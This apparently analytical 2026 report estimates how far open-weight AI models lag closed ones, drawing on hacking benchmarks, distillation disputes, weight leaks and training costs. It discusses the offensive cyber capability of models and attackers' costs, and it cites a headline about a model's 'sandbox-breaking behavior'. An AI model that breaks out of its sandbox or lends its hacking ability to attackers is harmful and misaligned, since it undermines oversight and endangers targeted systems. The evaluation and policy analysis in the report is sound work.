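*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports the same contrast between the last two rows on a single benchmark, WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems.

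Open-weight models took longest to match GPT-3 and GPT-4, which had cost far more to train than most other developers were then spending. DeepSeek could follow o1-preview quickly, probably because the extra training that teaches a model to reason at length was cheap. OpenAI had already shown that such training worked, and DeepSeek had a good base model to apply it to. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) cites a computing cost of about $294,000 for the main part of that extra training. If low cost was the reason, new training methods should spread faster than gains that come from scale.

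### General ability

Epoch AI has measured the lag twice on its Capabilities Index. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points. Between January and May 2026, they trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

For each day it covered, the 2026 study took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for errors in the scores, the study recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up with an older model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

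The 5% rule shortens the lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 lagged by at least five months. But the margins of error overlap widely, so under the rule it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer closed model.

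When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six. The choice of rule therefore changes the average by more than the one month separating the two studies, so that difference is weak evidence that the gap is widening. A generous rule probably also explains why the average for 2023 to 2025 was only three months, even though open models took sixteen months to score above GPT-4. On scores alone, that one wait would bring the average for the whole period to nearly four months, even if there had been no lag the rest of the time.

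The true gap may also be larger because Epoch AI can include only models with enough public test results. Companies sometimes keep their best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### Hacking ability

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest would usually need an expert with over ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from April, matched a closed model from five months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

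A real attack links many such skills, so AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

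Open models were much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker could make about 70 attempts on a network with V4-Pro for the price of one with either Claude model. The extra attempts partly make up for using a weaker model, but only on attacks that it can sometimes complete.

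### Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 seemed to have almost closed the gap. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and later published its 2.8 trillion weights, TechInformed reports. According to Taboga, it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Fable 5 on 12.

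The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public and found it significantly worse at hacking than the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The leading US models averaged 76%, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

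On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

UK AISI / CAISI did not convert these results into months, but an earlier CAISI result gives a rough minimum for the lag. In that test, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, scored 57% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 came out a little over three months later and scored much lower, so its lag in building exploits was more than three months. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one study and 24% in the other, a difference too small to matter here.

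The institutes tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. For an ordinary user with bad intentions, the gap between Kimi K3 and a closed model is therefore smaller than the scores suggest, and Kimi K3 might even be more useful.

### Why the measurements disagree

The measurements cover different skills, and open models are better at some than at others. Distillation from Claude's answers may explain Kimi K3's uneven results, as those answers would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests.

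Some studies also measure one particular open model, which may not be the best available. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. Open models as a group lag by that much or less, because people can download whichever one is best.

Open models can look worse than they are if testers do too little elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. AISI did no special elicitation for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended.

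With better tools, open models can sometimes match closed ones. In November 2026, the Israeli security firm A Security gave seven models the same system of four cooperating agents and had them search specially built web applications for planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the five closed models. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, found 86%, the same as the best closed model. DeepSeek's model cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, not counting some parts of the scan, and the closed ones cost $9.54 to $31.85. But A Security tested no Anthropic models, and its software did part of the work, which would tend to hide differences between the models.

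Training aimed at benchmarks makes the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI's researchers cite evidence that open models do worse, relative to closed ones, on tests whose questions are private. GLM-5.2's results on PortBench fit this explanation. So does the lag of about seven months on Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, a skill that few developers are likely to train for.

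These two errors affect different users, so they do not simply cancel out. A skilled attacker or a company with good engineers can do the elicitation that AISI skipped, and will get more from an open model than its test scores suggest. Someone who uses a downloaded model as it comes for an unusual task will probably get less. Four to six months is a reasonable estimate of the lag in 2026 for familiar kinds of work, but six to eight months is safer for work that differs from the public benchmarks.

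### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of these estimates because people made predictions about it at the time. When Anthropic gave the model to selected partners on 7 April 2026, it warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). With the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in July, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. With the 2025 lag of six to ten months, they would match it between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat such a large jump.

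An anonymous website, *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, gave an 85% probability that downloadable models would reach "full parity" with Mythos Preview before the end of 2026, meaning they would match it in reasoning, software engineering and cybersecurity. It based this forecast on earlier catch-up times, which had fallen from 440 days to 106. A 106-day lag would have ended on 22 July. Kimi K3, released that month, scored little more than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

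Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made a bolder prediction in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolating the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's index to zero on the date in the title. The prediction would come true only if an open model matched the best closed model available that December. Any shrinking gap reaches zero if someone extends the line far enough, but that is no reason to expect closed developers to stop improving. In October, Epoch AI still measured open models as six to seven months behind at hacking.

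Mythos Preview's level is hard to define. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks after it, solved more security puzzles in CAISI's tests, 71% against 66%. But GPT-5.5 was much worse at building exploits, scoring 41% on ExploitBench against Mythos Preview's 57%. An open model could therefore match Mythos Preview in some kinds of hacking long before others.

The strongest candidate is GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it in mid-August and at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The weights were public by mid-September, five months after Mythos Preview appeared. In October, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed Mythos Preview's threshold "by all measures".

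That claim is too strong. In October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model on its index of hacking ability, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from October gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared, but counting from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular has found so far for an open model, though still behind the leading models. In Epoch AI's patch-gap experiment, GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, whose JavaScript engine is the target in ExploitBench.

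A test from November suggests that open models had caught up with Mythos Preview in breaking into networks. The evaluation company Vals built two simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. OpenAI's model is newer than Mythos Preview, which dates from April, so coming close to it is a stronger result than matching Mythos Preview. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek's achieved 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

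By late November 2026, open models had probably matched Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks, after a lag of five to seven months. The evidence that they had matched it at the hardest exploit development is weaker, and GLM-5.2's poor result on PortBench in July is a reason to doubt that they had done so in software engineering. The forecast of full parity by the end of the year looks overconfident, but the estimate of a general lag of four to seven months held up fairly well.

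Meanwhile, Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. In the company's own test, it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the flaw-finding results of Mythos 5.1 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

### Will companies keep publishing?

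The lag will stay at a few months only if developers near the frontier keep publishing weights. In 2026, those developers were mainly the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. In Epoch AI's data for the spring, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while OpenAI's best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.8. OpenAI's closed o3-mini had scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b in January 2025. If gpt-oss-120b had been the best open model in May 2026, the lag would have been at least sixteen months on scores alone, rather than four to six. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October made the world somewhat less dependent on Chinese developers.

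Publishing weights can make business sense. Taboga argues that customers often buy a whole service, not just a model, so a company can give away the weights and still earn money from hosting, support and other products. Moonshot AI charged about half as much for Kimi K3 as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot had so many customers that it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. Kimi K3's licence lets people use and modify the model, but larger companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. Z.ai published its models while doubling its revenue every year since 2022, to $105 million in 2025.

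American companies have similar reasons to release open weights. State of AI, an annual investors' report, argues that keeping weights closed may protect a technical lead but leave developers, local installations and foreign markets to rivals who publish theirs. US laboratories responded to DeepSeek-R1 partly by releasing open models of their own.

The business case is weaker for a company that sells little besides its model. In the three days around Kimi K3's launch, Z.ai's shares fell 35% and those of MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, fell 17%. Alibaba and Tencent also publish models but have other large businesses. Alibaba's shares fell 1% or less, and Tencent's fell slightly over 1%. Taboga warns that other news also affected prices, so the launch may not have caused all the losses. Still, a small laboratory that can suddenly lose its advantage to a rival's free model may find it hard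 to pay for larger and larger training runs.

Some Chinese developers already withhold the weights of some models or delay their release. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through hosted access. Z.ai added several weeks to the lag by giving GLM-5.3 to trusted partners first. If more companies do the same, the lag could grow even if none of them formally abandons open weights.

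Governments could also restrict open models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a post in Lambert's newsletter, predicts that each powerful new closed model will bring calls to ban open versions of it. The post argues that if the United States banned open models above some amount of training compute, another country would eventually train and release them. That is plausible, and it supports a forecast that capabilities will spread, but the delay could be years rather than months.

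The lag depends on the best company still publishing weights, so it wouldn't change much unless several companies stopped at about the same time. If only Z.ai stopped, people would download Kimi or DeepSeek models instead. The lag would grow steadily only if all the leading publishers stopped.

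## Copying by distillation, leak and theft

Even if every developer stopped publishing weights, others could still acquire a model's abilities without paying for its training. They could train their own model on its answers, or obtain its weights through a leak or theft.

However expensive a training run is, it produces a file, which is cheap to copy. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 TB, which fits on a portable drive and can be transferred over a gigabit connection in about three hours. Somebody with a copy only has to pay to run it, so the waiting-time formula doesn't apply to them.

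### What distillation transfers

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* explains, the term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, and originally had a narrower meaning. A "student" model learned to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gave to every possible answer. For a language model, this means making the following quantity as small as possible:

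D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability that the next token is x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 6%, the student learns from both numbers.

Companies that sell hosted access usually show customers only the model's text, not its full probabilities. Rivals therefore collect the hosted model's answers and train their own model to predict them, which is what most people now mean by distillation. This can work very well. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, and the trained model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult school mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead had it learn by trial and error.

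The student doesn't get the teacher's training data, or any ability that the collected answers don't show. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the students' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's, but the students had mostly picked up its style and had gained little or nothing on tasks that were rare in the training examples. The Decoder suggests that a lack of hacking examples in Claude's answers may likewise explain Kimi K3's weak results at hacking.

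Long tasks also expose small differences in reliability. A teacher that gets 99% of steps right and a student that gets 95% right look similar on short questions. If a task takes 32 steps and one mistake makes it fail, the teacher succeeds 72% of the time and the student 19%. Training on a teacher's finished answers also gives a student little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A developer can partly fix this by having the teacher grade the student's attempts.

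### The accusations against Chinese companies

Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude this way.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Abilities it allegedly sought |
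|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, programming, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming and the use of tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

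Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits. Many commentators were unsympathetic because Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded books illegally.

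Outsiders could not check the numbers because Anthropic published totals and one approximate example of a prompt, but no logs. SCSP, a Washington think tank, favours a firm response, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. It adds that the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models does not prove distillation, since Chinese engineers have also made real advances.

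In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the core of their development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the charge was baseless and that American companies use the same technique, including on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

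The American agencies' account lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. This error is a reason not to rely on the account's details, though it doesn't show that the whole account is wrong.

The dispute over Kimi K3 is easier for outsiders to examine. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Although nobody could train such a model from scratch in 15 days, a developer can add a teacher model's answers late in training. Fable 5 also had a score on Artificial Analysis's index in June, so some people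 had access before the date Xian gave.

Kimi K3 also sometimes calls itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found this in a significant share of its answers. But *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that Kimi K3 does not write like Claude, even when the prompt tells it that it is Claude. Its training data probably included text from Claude, but that text could have come from public websites or from a secret campaign.

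Large-scale distillation probably happened, since many separate sources describe it, but its effect on the open-weight lag is unclear. Anthropic attributed nearly 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek's models have been closer to the frontier. This comparison is weak evidence, because Anthropic could count only the traffic to Claude that it detected.

### What distillation does to the cost

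Distillation makes training data much cheaper. For illustration, if an answer averages 3,000 tokens and costs $15 per million tokens, 13 million answers cost about $600,000, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. The developer of the student model still needs a capable base model, so distillation helps a company like MiniMax far more than a criminal group, unless the group starts from somebody else's open weights.

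Distillation also affects the record of falling training costs. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from American models. If they are right, part of the saving came from work that other companies had paid for. A later developer can make the same saving only while it can get answers from a better model.

Developers are trying to make distillation harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that this figure refers to Claude's reasoning. Customers still receive the answers, which a rival can train on. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the estimate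 comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company does not know how long the defences will last.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. The setback would still matter for the open-weight lag, because Moonshot and Z.ai are independent laboratories.

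They could also use open-weight models as teachers, which requires no access to Claude or GPT. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects this practice to continue. American companies do it too. According to Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But an open teacher mainly helps weaker developers catch up with the best open models, and is less useful for catching up with closed ones. If Anthropic's defences hold and other American companies adopt similar ones, the open-weight lag should grow in 2027, at least for skills that depend on long reasoning.

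### The LLaMA leak

A leak of a model's weights transfers everything the model can do. The clearest case is LLaMA, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly.

Training the largest model had taken about a million chip-hours, or roughly $2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Anyone with an ordinary internet connection could now download it overnight. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall those people had already downloaded. By 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released free software that ran the smallest version on a MacBook.

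The leak gave people a model of this quality only four or five months early, because in July 2023 Meta published a better one, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak also doesn't show how hard it is to steal a closely guarded model, since Meta was already sending the weights to many outsiders.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

Model weights are hard to guard because a company has to keep them on thousands of chips to serve customers, and many employees need to work with them.

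The most detailed public assessment is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It describes five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would stop most operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that the highest level was not yet achievable and would need years of further work. In May 2025, Anthropic said its stricter security for Claude Opus 4 was meant to stop sophisticated criminals, but not state programmes aimed specifically at the company.

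Leading laboratories may therefore be able to protect their weights from most criminals but not from a determined major state. These assessments are one to two years older than the models of late 2026. Security may have improved since, but the models have also become much more valuable to steal.

A state that stole a model might not spread it, because it would have good reasons to keep the theft secret and the model to itself. Access would become broad only if the thief or a later buyer published the weights or sold them widely.

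### Does cheaper training make theft more likely?

As the cost of training a model with a given capability falls, smaller companies can afford to train one too. This gives thieves more targets, often with weaker security, and they need to succeed against only one. Small companies have lost models before. In October 2022, hackers stole software from the start-up NovelAI, and its image-generating model soon appeared online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older language model.

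If n developers each have a probability p of losing their weights to the public in a given year, and the risks are independent, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody has measured p. The table assumes 2% to show how much the number of developers matters.

| Time since the first model | Chance of a leak if three developers have such a model throughout | Chance of a leak if the number starts at three and triples each year |
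|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 6% |
| 2 years | 11% | 22% |
| 3 years | 17% | 55% |
| 4 years | 22% | 91% |

The risks are not fully independent, because many developers rely on the same cloud companies and software, and a single flaw could expose several of them at once. Leaks would then tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one would be lower than the table shows.

An objection is that cheaper training also reduces the reason to steal. Stealing a model that costs a billion dollars to train saves a company that billion, but only a million once the cost has fallen a thousandfold. If each year the number of developers tripled and the risk to each fell by two-thirds, the overall chance of a leak would stay at about 6% a year.

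This objection applies only to thieves who could otherwise train the model themselves. A criminal group without engineers gains from what it can do with the model, regardless of what training would have cost. But such a group has no reason to steal if it can legally download an equally good model. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so for most capabilities somebody will probably have published an equivalent before dozens of developers have a model to steal. Cheaper training is therefore most likely to increase theft when the thieves could not train the model themselves and the capability they want is so dangerous that every developer withholds it.

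### What one leak does to a forecast

If training costs fall 4x a year, a criminal group with $100,000 would have to wait 6.6 years before it could afford to train a model that originally cost $1 billion. If the chance of a public leak is 10% a year, there is about a 50% chance of a leak within that time. At 20% a year, the chance rises to 77%, and the median wait falls to about three years.

Running a leaked model still requires hardware. With $100,000, the group could run a model with 8 trillion weights on rented chips for only a week or two. It could also wait for a smaller equivalent, or pay someone else who runs the leaked model.

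The leaked copy also stays at the level it had when it leaked, unless somebody trains it further. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a copy of the best model would be 28 points behind after two years. One leak is enough to give people access to a fixed capability, but they would need a new leak every few months to keep up with the frontier.

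## What can keep the newest capabilities scarce

Cheaper training, open weights and leaks spread existing capabilities while the richest developers build better ones. Their biggest advantage is money, which buys larger training runs, more experiments and more running copies of each model. Secrecy and government controls can add to that advantage, though the restrictions on particular models in 2026 seem to have delayed others by weeks or months at most.

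### Two budgets

Pilz and colleagues describe how money turns into performance with a simple formula:

p = A(H(i))

A developer spends i dollars on computing for a training run, H converts those dollars into operations, and A converts the operations into the model's performance, p. Better chips improve H and better algorithms improve A. Both improvements make a given level of performance cheaper (the access effect) and increase the performance a developer can get for a given sum (the performance effect).

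Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on each training run and a start-up spends $10 million. Suppose also that the cost of a fixed capability falls 4x a year, and that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The 10 points are a rough inference from recent growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training compute has grown 5x a year and the ECI has risen 14 points a year, while algorithms have improved perhaps 3x to 6x a year.

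| Year | Start-up, $10 million a run | Leader, $1 billion a run | Leader whose spending grows 3.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 170 | 170 |
| 1 | 156 | 176 | 181 |
| 2 | 162 | 182 | 193 |
| 3 | 168 | 188 | 204 |
| 4 | 174 | 194 | 216 |
| 5 | 180 | 200 | 227 |

The start-up reaches the leader's original score of 170 after 3.3 years. By then a leader with a constant budget has reached 190, so the start-up is still 20 points behind. If the leader raises its spending 3.5x a year, the gap grows to 47 points in five years. The start-up still reaches 170 after 3.3 years, because the leader's later spending doesn't change the cost of an old capability. But the start-up takes about 0.9 years longer to match each year's new capabilities than it took to match the previous year's.

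No leader could keep this up for long, because a single run in year five would cost $525 billion, about thirteen times what Anthropic would spend on all its computing in a year at its late 2026 rate.

Pilz and colleagues add some exceptions. Followers catch up when a task has a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer brings any useful improvement. Direct competition instead favors the leader, since a trading firm with a slightly faster model can take most of the profit. And some capabilities never need a large budget. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so training costs would do little to keep a similar biological tool scarce.

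### Whether cheap models will catch up

MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson expect the gap between leading models and cheaper ones, which they call "meek", to shrink eventually even if the leaders keep raising their budgets. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises their argument. In their simulation, a developer with a growing budget pulls ahead of one with a fixed $1,000 budget for about five years, and then the lead shrinks.

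The lead shrinks because the researchers measure it as the difference between the two models' average errors in predicting text, and that error can't fall below a certain minimum. Under the scaling law that Barnett and Besiroglu used, ten times as much effective compute removes about 30% of a model's excess error, the part above that minimum. Suppose the cheap model's excess error is 0.30 and the leader trains with a thousand times as much compute. The leader's excess error is then about 0.10, and the gap is about 0.20. If efficiency then improves a thousandfold for both, their excess errors fall to about 0.10 and 0.035, and the gap shrinks to about 0.07.

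But the cheap model's excess error is still about three times the leader's, and on long tasks that ratio can matter more than the difference. If one model makes a fatal mistake on 3% of steps and another on 1%, the first has an even chance of finishing a 23-step task and the second a 69-step task. If the error rates fall to 0.3% and 0.1%, those lengths rise to 231 and 693 steps. The gap in error rates has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 0.2, but the better model can still do tasks three times as long. This is only an analogy, because prediction error is not the same as the chance of a fatal mistake, but it shows how two models could seem equal in conversation and differ greatly as agents.

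The MIT researchers also cite MMLU, a general knowledge test on which scores level off however much compute a developer adds. This is weak evidence, because no model can score above 100% on any such test. Artificial Analysis data on models with fixed running budgets show rapid convergence, but the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy calls these data sparse.

The researchers are unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn from synthetic data or from material chosen during training, since such models could go beyond imitating people. This is a serious limitation in 2026 because reasoning models, which account for much of the recent progress at the frontier, learn partly from their own attempts at problems.

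To settle the question, someone would have to compare, each year, the best model that anyone can train for a fixed sum, such as $1 million, with the best model at any price. No such yearly comparison seems to exist. It would need long tasks that no model has yet mastered. The difference in the length of task that the two models can complete should shrink if the MIT researchers are right, and stay the same or grow if the simple model of Pilz and colleagues is right.

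Open-weight models are an imperfect substitute for closed ones. They trailed closed models by an average of 7 index points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026, and the gap shows no sign of closing. But their developers have raised spending and probably learned from closed models' answers, so the comparison is little evidence of what developers could achieve on a fixed budget.

### What the leaders spend

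*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute at release. The estimates covered electricity and the value that the chips lost during the final training run. By this measure, costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x). GPT-4 was the most expensive, at $40 million. If the trend continued, a frontier training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

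More recent estimates are higher. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports growth of 3.5x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gave the same rate in November 2026.

Starting from $40 million in March 2023, the cost of the most expensive training run would reach about $740 million by July 2026 if it grew 2.4x a year, and $2.6 billion if it grew 3.5x. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record in Epoch AI's database and puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits the slower rate better. However, this is a personal dashboard, and the database may be missing the most expensive runs because companies seldom disclose their costs.

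The final training run is also a poor guide to what leading developers spend on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Total computing bills, which also include the cost of serving customers, have grown faster still. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's bill is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

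Buying the chips takes far more money than a single training run uses up. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the cost of the run. A start-up can rent chips instead, but estimates of training costs based on public rental prices were on average about twice as high as those for developers who own their chips. Google, Amazon and Meta also design their own chips, which probably lowers their computing costs.

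Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to building frontier models independently. A determined state can build a model as capable as last year's best, but doing so takes chips, power and experienced researchers as well as money.

The leading AI companies have not cut their spending as costs have fallen. In an essay written soon after DeepSeek-R1 came out, Epoch AI argued that better methods make large training runs more attractive, since each dollar buys more performance. DeepSeek-V3's design improvements should also work at much larger scale, so richer companies can copy them and get further ahead. Distillation, by contrast, mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper.

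The essay also describes how spending could level off. US investment in computing rose to about 1% of national output by 2000, and then that share fell, perhaps because most customers already had what they needed. AI spending could follow the same pattern if most people become satisfied with the chatbot they have. The essay considers this unlikely because AI that can replace workers could draw on the money now spent on wages. Wages make up about 60% of US output, while spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% when the essay was written. Spending should also level off if the MIT researchers are right and customers stop noticing improvements. Through late 2026, there is no sign of levelling off at Anthropic or OpenAI.

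### How many copies, and for how long

Capability also depends on how many copies of a model someone can run and for how long. Suppose an AI agent costs $10 an hour to run. A criminal group with $100,000 can run one agent for about fourteen months, or a thousand for ten hours. A company with $10 billion a year can run about 114,000 continuously. Even if both have the same weights, only the company can check millions of programs for flaws.

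Running more copies of a weaker model can partly make up for its lower capability. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that never succeeds gains nothing from more copies. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, so an attacker who could pay for more attempts could reasonably expect more successes. It never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, so more attempts might not have helped there.

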